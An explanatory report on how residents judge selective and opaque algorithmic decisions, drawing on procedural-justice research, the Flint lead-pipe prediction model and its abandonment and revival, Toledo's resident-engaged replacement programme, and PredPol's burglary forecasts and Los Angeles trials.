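# Predictive policing and public trust: how residents judge selective and opaque algorithmic decisions

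## What predictive policing is, and what residents judge when they judge it

Predictive policing applies statistical models to past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. The term caught on in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven agencies to develop models, according to a history by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The name has since gone out of fashion, and forecasting has mostly moved into larger software suites that also include tools such as gunshot detection and facial recognition.

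Police forecast crime long before they had software for it. A sergeant who sent extra officers to streets with a bad reputation was making a prediction that outsiders could hardly inspect. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, argued at a 2024 workshop that the alternative to a forecast is the sergeant's hunch, and that critics should compare the two (proceedings published as National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025). That seems right as far as it goes, but residents can argue with a sergeant at a meeting more easily than they can argue with a score in a database. People in other cities have had the same difficulty when public agencies used models to search for lead pipes or welfare fraud.

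### From past records to a patrol car

A place-based prediction is a forecast about a location, such as a grid square or a street block. It relies on the tendency of crime to cluster. Ratcliffe and a colleague found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, the chance of another within 400 feet was 33% higher than expected. A person-based prediction is a forecast or risk score about a named individual. It is based on the premise that a small share of people account for most violent crime, and it may concern likely victims as well as likely offenders. Several speakers told the National Academies workshop that police use such scores much less often than place-based forecasts. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals.

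Analysts begin with calls from the public, crime reports and sometimes arrest records. The choice of records matters because arrests partly reflect where officers were, and calls reflect who was willing to phone. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that a problem that worries a whole neighbourhood never reaches the official data if nobody reports it. A model then uses the records to score each place or person, on the assumption that future crime will resemble recorded crime. CNA (2020), a US research organisation, gives this assumption as a reason why forecasts can reinforce old bias. The agency then makes a deployment decision, choosing where, when and on whom to use a tool or send its staff. No force can be everywhere, so the usual result is selective deployment, in which some places or people get the tool or service and others do not.

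A hypothetical city has enough cars to give 50 blocks an extra patrol each night. The police give every block one point for each burglary in the past year and two more for each one in the last four weeks. Alder Street had six burglaries in the year, two of them recent, and scores 10. Birch Street, the next block over, had seven, one of them recent, and scores 9. Alder Street ranks 50th and Birch Street 51st, so only Alder Street gets the extra patrol, although Birch Street had more burglaries over the year.

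The line falls there because the police had 50 cars, and a 51st would have moved it. The ranking could also have changed easily. If one more recent burglary on Birch Street had been recorded, its score would be 12, and it would have got the patrol instead of Alder Street. If officers on Alder Street record offences that go unrecorded next door, and the police later count such offences in the score, the gap between the streets will widen. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's own decisions produce the data that justify its later decisions.

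Police decide separately what officers do with the list. In the Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned small zones of the city to ordinary policing or to one of three responses: telling officers about the forecast, sending an unmarked car, or sending a marked car. Only the marked cars reduced property crime. The 31% reduction amounted to about three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids. The researchers found no difference in violent crime. At the workshop, Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar at the University of California, Davis, warned that an officer who has repeatedly seen a block in the forecasts may keep concentrating on it when no current forecast points there.

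### Trust, and whether a system deserves it

In this report, trust means a person's willingness to rely on an agency or system whose conduct they cannot check. Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the system is.

Suppose the police publish an attractive map, a friendly officer presents it at a residents' meeting, and the residents leave satisfied. But the algorithm's hit rate, the share of its selections that turn out to be correct, is no better than if the blocks had been chosen at random. These residents trust an untrustworthy system. Now suppose the forecasts are right far more often than chance and outside auditors have found the errors evenly spread across districts, but residents distrust the system because they remember years of rough stops. A campaign to raise trust would mislead residents in the first case, even if it served those in the second well.

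Even an expert can find it hard to work out how much trust is appropriate. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the National Academies workshop that trust in a technology depends on whether it works and whether it is fair. Both are hard to judge in predictive policing. Tools that forecast offending can usually be checked only against arrests, which include wrongful arrests and leave out crimes for which no one was arrested. Redmiles also counted at least 21 computational definitions of fairness, and no tool can satisfy all of them at once.

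Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. The review *Police legitimacy and procedural justice for children and youth* sets out several scholarly definitions, some of which put more stress on consent or moral rightness. Legitimacy differs from trust, so someone on Birch Street may think the burglary score is worthless and still accept that the police chief has the right to decide where police cars go. A neighbour may find the forecasts impressive but deny that the police had the right to buy the software without a public vote.

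### Tyler's theory of procedural fairness

People can object to the patrol list on grounds of distributive or procedural fairness. Distributive fairness concerns whether the resulting benefits and burdens fall fairly across people. Procedural fairness concerns whether the agency making the decision is neutral and respectful, hears the affected person's side and gives reasons. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, make the same distinction, and within procedural fairness they separate how authorities reach a decision from how they treat people face to face.

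The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that procedure has large effects of its own. Researchers in this tradition commonly name four components of procedural justice, which Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, list as voice (people get to tell their side), neutrality, dignity and respect, and trustworthy motives. According to the theory, police who behave this way come to seem more legitimate, and people who see the police as legitimate accept decisions that go against them and obey the law because they think they should, whatever the chance of punishment. Tyler et al. (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, contrast this with the older reliance on sanctions, which in their view had failed to deal with public distrust.

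The review *Procedural Justice in Policing* cites similar survey results from Australia, China, England, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea. An abstract in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) describes a Dutch study of 483 litigants at a district court. Those who thought the procedure was fair also tended to trust judges more, and this link was stronger among people whose outcomes were relatively unfavourable.

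The theory only partly fits a patrol list. Respect and voice apply to encounters with the police, but a household on Birch Street never has one. Its complaint might be that no patrol car came. Some older criteria fit better. Tyler, in *What is Procedural Justice?*, discusses six from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, including accuracy, correctability and consistency, which means similar treatment and outcomes across people or over time. Neighbours are likely to consider consistency first. The police applied one formula to every block, so in one sense they were perfectly consistent, but two nearly identical streets got opposite results.

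Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, the theory's best-known critics, object that its evidence is largely correlational. People who say the police treated them fairly also say the police are legitimate, but a person who already respects the police may remember the same traffic stop more kindly. In a 2017 reply, Tyler largely granted that there were few experiments in policing, but argued that experiments in other settings were enough to go ahead with reform. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, answered that the lack of experiments had never been their main objection. They argued that views of the police form over a lifetime, through history, community and family as well as personal contact, and doubted that a few courteous encounters would change them. They still think fair treatment is worth having for its own sake.

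Experiments support part of the theory. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly give survey respondents different versions of a short scenario and ask them to judge it. In one such study, *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, respondents who read about fair police behaviour reported more trust than those who read about unfair behaviour (an average of 3.70 against 3.01) and somewhat more belief in police legitimacy (3.28 against 2.80). These respondents were reacting to a story they had read minutes earlier. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* covers real encounters, reporting a review of 28 studies of police training. People who dealt with officers in the training programmes had higher odds of reporting fair treatment (1.47 times), cooperation (1.62) and satisfaction (1.75). The estimate for legitimacy was similar (1.58), but it came from only seven evaluations and could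 be due to chance.

The trial closest to predictive policing took place at crime hot spots, the small high-crime areas where place-based forecasts tend to send officers. Weisburd and colleagues picked 40 high-crime residential street segments in each of Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half the segments officers with 40 hours of training in procedural fairness and the other half officers with a short standard briefing. Over nine months, observers who rode along without knowing which group they were watching found that the trained officers behaved more fairly. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests than the comparison officers. Compared with residents of the other streets, residents of the streets assigned trained officers became less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force, but their ratings of police fairness and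 legitimacy barely changed. One explanation is that untrained officers still accounted for roughly two fifths to a half of police time on the streets assigned trained officers. Nagin and Telep's explanation also fits, since nine months is short compared with a lifetime.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that whether people accept a policy decision depends overwhelmingly on whether they like it. In the field experiments, Swedish school classes received money and had to give it to charity or spend it on a party, under randomly assigned decision procedures. Fair procedures affected how fair the pupils thought the decision was, but getting their way mattered far more to whether they accepted it. A deployment decision is a citywide policy that affects a particular street, so neither the police-encounter studies nor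 the policy studies match it exactly. Still, a fair procedure would probably not lead most Birch Street residents to accept a decision that went against them.

*The Limits of Procedural Justice* warns that reforming how officers treat people can draw attention away from when police should use their authority at all. A courteous officer may still be visiting someone the police should have left alone.

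### What a resident may want to know

A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out whether an agency uses it, how it works or why it selected them. Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia told the National Academies workshop that people have a right to know when, where, why and how an agency is using a technology. An agency may disclose some of these things but not others.

A Birch Street resident who reads in the newspaper that the police score blocks for burglary can argue about whether they should. If the police publish the formula, the resident can also object to how it works, for example because recent burglaries count for too much. But only a resident who knows why Birch Street scored 9, when the cut-off was 10, can point out that the police missed a burglary on the 14th. The police can fairly reply that a public list of scores would also show burglars which blocks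 have no patrol. That concern may justify telling residents privately, but it is a weaker reason to tell them nothing.

An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect its code, data or documentation, and explainable if the agency using it can give the reasons for a result in terms the affected person understands. A city could publish all the code for a large machine-learning model without helping residents understand its results. It could also tell residents of Alder Street, "You had two burglaries this month," while the vendor keeps the software secret, which would give them a reason but no way to check that it was the real one. Journalists and academics need access to conduct independent audits, as Redmiles noted, whereas a householder mostly wants an explanation they can understand. Some tools, such as risk terrain modelling, are both open to inspection and fairly easy to explain.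 Risk terrain modelling scores places by features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties, and the R Street Institute says it has avoided much of the criticism that commercial tools attract.

### Burdens and benefits

An agency can select someone for a burden, such as a search or a visit from deputies, or pass someone over for a benefit, such as a new water pipe. A person under suspicion asks what the evidence was, while a person left out asks what rule put the neighbours first. The relevant errors also differ. A hit rate covers only the blocks on the police's list, so it can be high even if burglaries occur on every block left off.

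How a prediction is framed also affects how people judge it. Courts' use of risk scores for bail and parole is less controversial than police lists. At the National Academies workshop, John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND suggested this is partly because courts can present the score as a chance of lighter supervision. Police can likewise present a crime map as a way to help an area. In Newark, New Jersey, a map of gun violence led to conversations with shop owners and customers and then to new street lighting.

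Police presence can be a burden or a benefit. One Alder Street family may sleep better with a patrol car nearby, while another may have a teenage son whom officers keep stopping. Speakers at the National Academies workshop described both sides. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, reported fears that forecasts would justify over-policing of disadvantaged areas and more street stops. Ratcliffe pointed out that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, that over 90% were non-white, and that police had historically served their communities badly. Complaints of too many police in one district and too few in the next may therefore both be justified.

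The same resident can make both complaints. The National Academies' *Community Safety and Policing* (2021) describes a man who told a researcher that police filled quotas by locking up Black men. He also called the police "petty" because they pursued small crimes while "hardened criminals" were left alone.

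## Flint: why one house was dug up and the neighbour's was not

When Flint, Michigan, used a predictive model to help decide which homes should get new water pipes first, the complaints came from households that crews had passed over. In April 2014 an emergency manager appointed by the state to cut costs moved the city from Detroit's water supply to the Flint River. Officials failed to treat the river water against corrosion, and lead from old pipes leached into the taps. State regulators began notifying the city of violations that December, but the city kept telling residents that the water was safe, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Flint went back to Detroit water after 18 months.

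Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main under the street. In 2016 the city set out to replace as many lead and galvanised steel lines as it could afford (published counts often call both "lead lines"). It did not know where they were, and digging up a single line could cost thousands of dollars.

### How the model scored each home

A group of volunteer researchers, mostly from the University of Michigan, offered to predict which homes had lead pipes. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes their method. The city gave them data on nearly 56,000 properties. Officials also found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with a set of annotated maps. Many entries listed two materials without indicating which part of the pipe each referred to, and others were blank. When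 crews and inspectors checked 1,489 homes that the city had recorded as having copper pipes, about a quarter did not have copper all the way from the main to the house.

The researchers therefore treated the old records as one clue among several. A home's age, value and location were the most informative traits. Cheaper homes and those built during or before the Second World War were more likely to have lead pipes under the street. *Technologies for Lead Service Line Inventories and Mapping* (Schwartz, 2022) reports that the model's hit rate was 71% with age alone and 89% with every available trait. Eric Schwartz helped build the model and later co-founded BlueConduit, which sells such predictions to other cities, so he has a financial interest in the higher figure.

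This kind of model learns from homes whose pipes have already been inspected, and the first such homes in Flint were very unrepresentative. The city chose 36 homes for a pilot because they had high lead readings, pregnant women or young children, and 33 had dangerous pipes. In the next phase, 165 of the first 171 digs (96%) found lead in the public section of the line, far more than the 40% suggested by the city's records. The researchers warned of the problem and estimated in late 2016 that the city would have to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines.

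But officials had picked these homes because they expected to find lead there, and most were in just three neighbourhoods. A model trained on them would predict too much lead everywhere else, for much the same reason that arrest records from heavily patrolled streets can mislead a crime forecast. The estimate did prove too high. Crews had found about 13,000 lead lines by the end of the work, though Flint's many empty houses may explain some of the gap.

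To correct the sample, the researchers needed to check the pipes at homes nobody had a special reason to suspect. Contractors suggested a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, leaving a small hole through which a worker can see the pipe. A test dig cost as little as $250 and often needed no permission from the resident. A full excavation cost about $2,500 if the pipe was copper and $5,000 if the crew had to replace it. At those prices, testing first saves money on average whenever the chance of lead is below 90%, because excavating without a test then carries more than a one-in-ten risk of wasting $2,500. The main drawback was that 20% to 25% of attempts failed because a hydrovac could not get through pavement.

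The researchers then used a machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees to estimate each unchecked home's probability of having lead. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates for location, and moved those for precincts with few digs towards the city average so that a few results would not count for too much. Crews tested some homes and replaced lines at others, recording what they found in a phone app. The researchers retrained the model on the new results and repeated the cycle. In the design that Abernethy and colleagues recommend, replacement crews always go to the homes with the highest probabilities, while test digs favour homes where the result would improve the model most.

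Flint followed this design only in part. The researchers had wide discretion over the test digs, and chose some homes to be representative of the city and others because they looked interesting. They had less influence over replacements, where politics and logistics mattered more. Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran the programme until late 2017, first chose homes by their age, reports of bad water and whether small children or old people lived there, and divided the work among ten small zones. So the programme's early success was not due to the model alone.

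The model still predicted well, and was right about 91.6% of the 1,606 homes that the researchers had held back from training. A household that the city skips would care more about how many lead lines the model misses, and Abernethy and colleagues give two contradictory figures for this, 3% and 27%. Only the 3% is compatible with the overall accuracy, because roughly three quarters of the homes had lead, and missing 27% of those would have pushed accuracy below 80%. Even the 3% comes from a set of homes with far more lead than the city as a whole, and it might not hold in the newer outer districts.

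The model scored each house separately, and as Schwartz pointed out, a home with a high probability can stand next to one with a low probability. Suppose that number 12 dates from 1940 and its neighbour, number 14, from 1985. The family at number 14 sees a crew dig up the pavement next door and lay a new pipe. They do not see the probabilities, and until 2020 no public map showed them.

### From 70% to 15%

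By the end of 2017, workers had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70.5%, according to *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, Route Fifty's reprint of an *Atlantic* article by Alexis Madrigal. The city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to speed up the work. By mid-December 2018, crews had explored another 10,531 properties and found 1,567 lead lines, a hit rate of 14.9%.

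Some of the problems came from ordinary mismanagement. AECOM signed its contract nearly three months after McDaniel's ended, so the two teams never overlapped. Schwartz sent AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong said the firm had received only a heat map of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

Policy also determined where crews dug. Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every ward, and Wong recalled that the administration did not want to explain to a council member why a district had no crews. The firm drew ten zones across the city and began with 600 addresses in each. Midway through the year, crews found lead in some pipes that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes, and Weaver ordered full excavations instead. She also told crews to dig at every house in the areas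 where they worked, including those the model rated as probably safe. According to Weaver, residents used to say, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

That complaint is about consistency, one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, and digging up the whole block resolves it completely. But it finds fewer lead lines per dig, as the ward figures show. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 163 addresses in the Fifth Ward, an older district near the centre, and found lead at 156 (96%). In the Second Ward, on the outskirts, they dug at 1,220 and found lead at 46 (4%). The Second Ward got about a third of the city's digs and the Fifth about a twenty-fifth. Moving 100 digs from the Second to the Fifth would have uncovered about 92 more lead lines, as long as the Fifth still had homes to check.

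The loss of the model cannot explain the whole drop from 70% to 15%. Each lead line that crews removed left one fewer to find, and the 2017 crews had started in the areas where lead was most common. When the programme ended in 2026, crews had dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines and cut off another 1,380, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses with about 6,750 lead lines among them. Even if a perfect model had led crews to all of those lines in the 10,531 digs of 2018, the hit rate would have been about 64%.

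The same subtraction shows that the 2018 programme did worse than random selection would have. About 29% of the remaining addresses had lead, or 23% excluding the lines that crews cut off without replacing. Crews who picked addresses at random would have found lead about a quarter of the time, while AECOM's crews found it 15% of the time. Spreading the work across the wards, which was meant to be neutral, sent crews disproportionately to places with little lead.

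In a February 2018 report on the first 8,800 or so digs, state officials assumed that the share of digs that found lead would keep falling, and concluded that Flint probably had no more than 18,000 lead lines. The groups suing the city called the method flawed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The conclusion turned out to be right, but it did not justify digging so little in the Fifth Ward, where nearly every dig found lead.

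### What a 5% risk asks of the household next door

Suppose the model gives number 14 a 5% chance of having a lead line, which is close to the rate crews found in the Second Ward. If the city never digs at 1,000 homes with that score, about 50 families will unknowingly go on drinking water that has passed through lead.

Finding those 50 lead lines by full excavation at all 1,000 homes would cost $2.6 million, or $52,500 per line, at the prices Abernethy and colleagues give. Among homes with an 80% chance of lead, the cost per line is about $5,600. At the low-risk homes, testing with a hydrovac first and digging only where crews see lead would cut the cost to about $10,000 per line. Weaver's decision to give up hydrovacs therefore made it much more expensive to reassure low-risk households. She did have a reason, since crews had missed some lead in the small hydrovac holes, and a resident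 who had already been told once that the water was safe might well want the "100 percent guarantee" that Weaver said a full dig provided.

The household at number 14 also has to believe that the 5% is correct. Wong told *The Atlantic* that the city would have had to tell residents "You'll have to trust a computer model," and that they would never do so. Trust in the model might have been appropriate, but the household had no way to check the figure, and the government that would have vouched for it had already dismissed complaints about the water.

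Residents had another good reason to object in 2017. That year's settlement required the city to excavate at least 18,000 homes, but about 28,400 turned out to be eligible. A family with a low score could not be sure that its turn would ever come, which is a much greater grievance than having to wait until last.

Equal treatment made households with lead wait longer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 homes have lead, roughly the proportion in Flint, and a crew digs up 100 homes a month until it has done them all. If it takes the homes in random order, the average household with lead waits five months. If a good model lets the crew find all 400 in the first 500 digs, that wait falls to two and a half months. Households with copper wait about six and a half months for reassurance instead of five. The crew digs the same number of holes either way. No real model would find the last few lead lines so neatly,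 but the exchange is lopsided, because households with lead get two and a half fewer months of possible exposure while those with copper get less than two more months of uncertainty.

*Legal Battle to Remove Flint’s Lead Pipes is Officially Closed*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was one of the parties that sued Flint, notes that health experts agree no level of lead exposure is safe and that lead can damage children's brains. The settlement also paid for tap filters, which could protect a family while it waited if someone fitted them and kept changing the cartridges.

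The case for targeting seems very strong if the city eventually digs at every home, but much weaker if it never reaches some of them. The probability of lead alone is also a questionable basis for deciding which homes come first. A family with a new baby and a 60% chance of lead should arguably come before a childless couple with a 90% chance. The city's early lists, which gave priority to young children and pregnant women, reflected this better than a ranking by probability alone would have. The 2018 rule is hard to defend, because under it a ward's share of the digging had little to do with either its lead or its children. Pastor Allen Overton of Concerned Pastors for Social Action, the community group that gave the lawsuit its name, complained that the city was counting "holes dug" when it should have been counting lead pipes removed.

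### The plaintiffs bring the model back

Concerned Pastors, NRDC, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and Flint resident Melissa Mays had sued the city and state in January 2016, which led to the 2017 settlement. In 2018 the organisations asked Schwartz and his colleagues to analyse AECOM's results. Dimple Chaudhary, an NRDC lawyer, said the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig. Setting the model aside had not made the decisions more open. The state, which reimbursed the contractors, said it would suspend payments.

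In February 2019 the two sides agreed that the city would return to the model and dig first at up to 5,200 of the addresses most likely to need new pipes, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. Homes not on that list would follow. NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019), a short, plain fact sheet for residents, said that the city would start with about 4,500 homes, chosen by age, value and location, and that crews planned to dig at all the others afterwards.

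The plaintiffs' position does not fit well with Wong's view that citizens would refuse to trust a computer model. They had good reason to distrust the city, yet they went to court to make it use a model. Arthur Woodson, a resident, told the city council in early 2019 that officials should have been using the model all along (Water Online, 2019). This evidence comes from only a few activists and one speaker at a meeting, and other residents did complain about being skipped. Still, much of the distrust seems to have been aimed at the government, and the plaintiffs seem to have been willing to accept a ranking once a federal court backed the promise to reach everyone.

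Schwartz also wanted crews to check every line. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019), he welcomed the mayor's goal and disagreed only about the order. He expected crews to find lead at another 2,000 to 2,500 homes. The city had replaced about 8,000 lines by then and eventually replaced nearly 11,000 under the settlement, so his forecast was probably several hundred too low. If the city had stopped digging at the predicted number, some homes would still have lead pipes.

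The second round of targeting worked better than digging everywhere had, though not nearly as well as targeting in 2017. Between March 2019 and October 2020, the total rose from about 21,000 digs and 8,000 replacements to 26,106 digs and 9,736 replacements. About 34% of the new digs led to a replacement, more than double the 2018 rate. These digs included homes on the priority list and some that were unlikely to need a replacement.

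The city then refused to excavate about 180 homes in University Park and Smith Village because it said they were too new to have lead. Judge David Lawson rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). The city's own records for the area were full of gaps and assumptions. Three of the eight homes it had already checked there needed new lines, and the model predicted lead or galvanised steel at 48 of the 180. Lawson held that the likelihood of finding lead bears on "the question of priority" and does not excuse the city from doing the work. He also noted that the agreement let residents, not the city, decide whether to turn down a dig.

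In the same year, after a resident asked Schwartz for a map, NRDC and the modellers put the predictions online, where residents could see them for the first time. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes the map, which let anyone in Flint click on a home to see its pipe's known or likely material. By then the argument over neighbours' houses was at least two years old, so we can't tell from Flint whether residents would have accepted being skipped in 2017 if someone had shown them their score and explained it.

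### The last pipes

The programme missed its original deadline of January 2020 despite the return to the model. The pandemic, a change of engineering firms and the difficulty of getting permission to dig on private land all delayed the work. The plaintiffs went back to court six times, and in March 2024 Lawson found the city in contempt for failing to comply with an earlier order, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state then took over the remaining work. In July 2025 the city and the plaintiffs confirmed that crews had replaced all the lead lines covered by the settlement, as the State of Michigan's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025) reported.

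Crews found roughly 500 more lead lines that the settlement did not cover, and they removed the last known active one on 31 July 2026. The replacement effort cost about $140 million, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), an announcement from Michigan's environment department, EGLE. In the first half of 2026, 90% of the water samples used for the official calculation had 3 parts per billion of lead or less, against a state limit of 12.

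In 2017 residents wanted to know why crews were not digging at their homes, but by 2025 the city was struggling to get residents to let crews in. *Flint's Water Crisis Nears a Technical End*, a commentary in the Jacksonville Free Press, reports that about 2,500 homes remained unchecked in 2025 because the owner or occupant had refused or had never answered. It argues that Flint has replaced its pipes but has not regained residents' trust. Some of those people surely distrusted the city, but others were absent landlords or hard to reach, and no source gives a breakdown. Where owners would not consent, the city disconnected the water. Anyone who wants it back will have to pay for the inspection and any new pipe, Michigan Public reported.

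Mays had mixed feelings about the milestone and told NBC Palm Springs that residents were still recovering from the harm to their health (*Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort*, 2026). Community leaders still recommend filters.

### Toledo starts with the residents

Toledo, Ohio, hired Schwartz's company after Flint and tried to avoid both of the early mistakes made there. The partners planned to train the model on a representative sample of the city's service lines from the start, according to Route Fifty's *AI helps Toledo get the lead out* (2020). They also meant to use the predictions for more than digging, so that a home waiting for a new pipe might get a filter or advice. The federal Environmental Protection Agency paid for the model and a public education campaign.

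Freshwater Future, a non-profit that works on clean water around the Great Lakes, involved residents before the work began. Its organiser in Toledo, Alexis Smith, lived in one of the affected neighbourhoods. In Science Friday's *After Flint’s Crisis, An Algorithm Helps Citizens Find Lead Pipes* (2021), she said that her neighbours were frustrated at first by the prospect of waiting, but less so once organisers asked them to help, for instance by supplying the history of their homes. This gave residents a say and improved the model's data. Smith also said that many people in Toledo still bought bottled water because they had not believed the city's assurances since 2014, when toxic algae made the tap water undrinkable for three days.

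Toledo put its predictions on a public map that shows the verified or predicted material at each address. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Lead-Free Water Challenge* credits the predictions with helping to move the projected completion date from 2050 to 2027. Money must have helped too. When Smith spoke, the city was offering homeowners loans to replace their part of the pipe, which poorer families could hardly afford to repay. The city later used federal pandemic funds to replace the privately owned parts for free, as it told residents when it asked them to register. According to *Toledo Announces City-wide Lead Service Line Replacement Plan*, published by the city's vendor, BlueConduit, the mayor said that public meetings had moved lead pipes to the top of the city's list.

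Nobody seems to have measured whether the meetings or the map made people in Toledo more willing to wait, and free pipes for everyone would have softened complaints anyway. The city also relies less than Flint did on the model to decide the order of work. According to the City of Toledo's *Program Overview*, it replaces its own section of each line to coincide with road construction, so a resident who asks why the next street went first may be told it was due for roadworks.

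## Los Angeles and Santa Cruz: forecast boxes for police patrols

A burglary forecast is harder to check than a prediction in Flint, where crews could dig to find out. The forecast expires at the end of the shift, and if officers visit the place and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the burglar. This has made it hard to judge PredPol, one of the first crime-forecasting programs and reportedly the most widely used, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology. Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol and released it in 2011.

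For each shift, a police department using PredPol received a map with a fixed number of boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. The map did not name suspects. Officers were supposed to patrol the boxes when they had no calls to answer. The company suggested about six minutes an hour, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023).

### How the program ranked blocks

One burglary on a street makes another more likely for a while, partly because burglars return to places they know. PredPol's designers modelled this with a self-exciting point process, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected number of crimes per day in a box at time t as:

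λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum adds a contribution from each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. The program cannot observe which burglaries set off which others, so it starts with a guess, finds the values of μ, θ and ω that best fit, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Some versions of the model also let a crime raise the risk in nearby boxes, but the one in the Los Angeles trials counted only crimes in the same box and used no data on race or income.

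Suppose Alder Street and Birch Street, the neighbouring blocks in the hypothetical city, each fill one box. Birch Street had more burglaries over the year, so its background rate is higher, at 0.015 a day against 0.013. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1, so that a new burglary adds 0.02 at first and about a tenth less each day. Alder Street's recent burglaries, three and nine days ago, add 0.015 and 0.008, which brings its score to 0.036. Birch Street's only recent burglary was 20 days ago and adds 0.003, for a score of 0.018. The older burglaries add almost nothing. If the last box on the map goes to a block scoring 0.030, Alder Street gets patrols and Birch Street does not. After two weeks with no burglaries, Alder Street's score would fall to 0.019, and the street would probably lose its box.

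Even with a score of 0.036, Alder Street has only about a 1.8% chance of a burglary in a 12-hour shift, so officers will almost always find no burglary. Any forecast of rare events in small places will have a low hit rate, which makes the boxes hard to justify to residents who see police circling a quiet street.

### Did the boxes work?

Mohler and colleagues tested the program in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw determined which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

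The algorithm was more accurate than the analysts. On days when officers in the Southwest division were not using the algorithm's boxes, the boxes covered about 1.3% of the division's area and contained 4.7% of the target crimes. The analyst's boxes, tested in the same way, contained 2.1%. In Kent, England, where the researchers tested only accuracy, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, against 6.8% for the analyst's, and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, against 4.0%. The analysts were a fairly weak comparison, since a simple map of the past week's crimes did about as well as they did. Even the algorithm's boxes rarely contained a crime. In Southwest, there were 46 crimes in roughly 4,700 of them, or about one per hundred boxes.

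The algorithm's boxes moved much less than the analyst's. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. A family living in one of the algorithm's boxes could therefore expect patrols for weeks, while a family just outside might get none in that time.

The patrols' effect on crime is less clear. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction in crime at average patrol levels when officers used the algorithm's map, and no significant effect for the analysts' maps. But they got these figures by comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and they did not randomise that time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they probably had more free time on days with less crime. Some of the apparent effect could therefore be due to low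 crime allowing longer patrols.

Because days were randomly assigned, algorithm days and analyst days can be compared directly, and they hardly differed. The Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Southwest's published totals leave out some analyst shifts. A difference of a few per cent would be hard to detect in such small numbers, so the trial does not show that the program failed. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, acknowledge that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm cut crime more than the analysts did. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler co-founded PredPol, and three of their five co-authors on the original trial sat on its advisory board.

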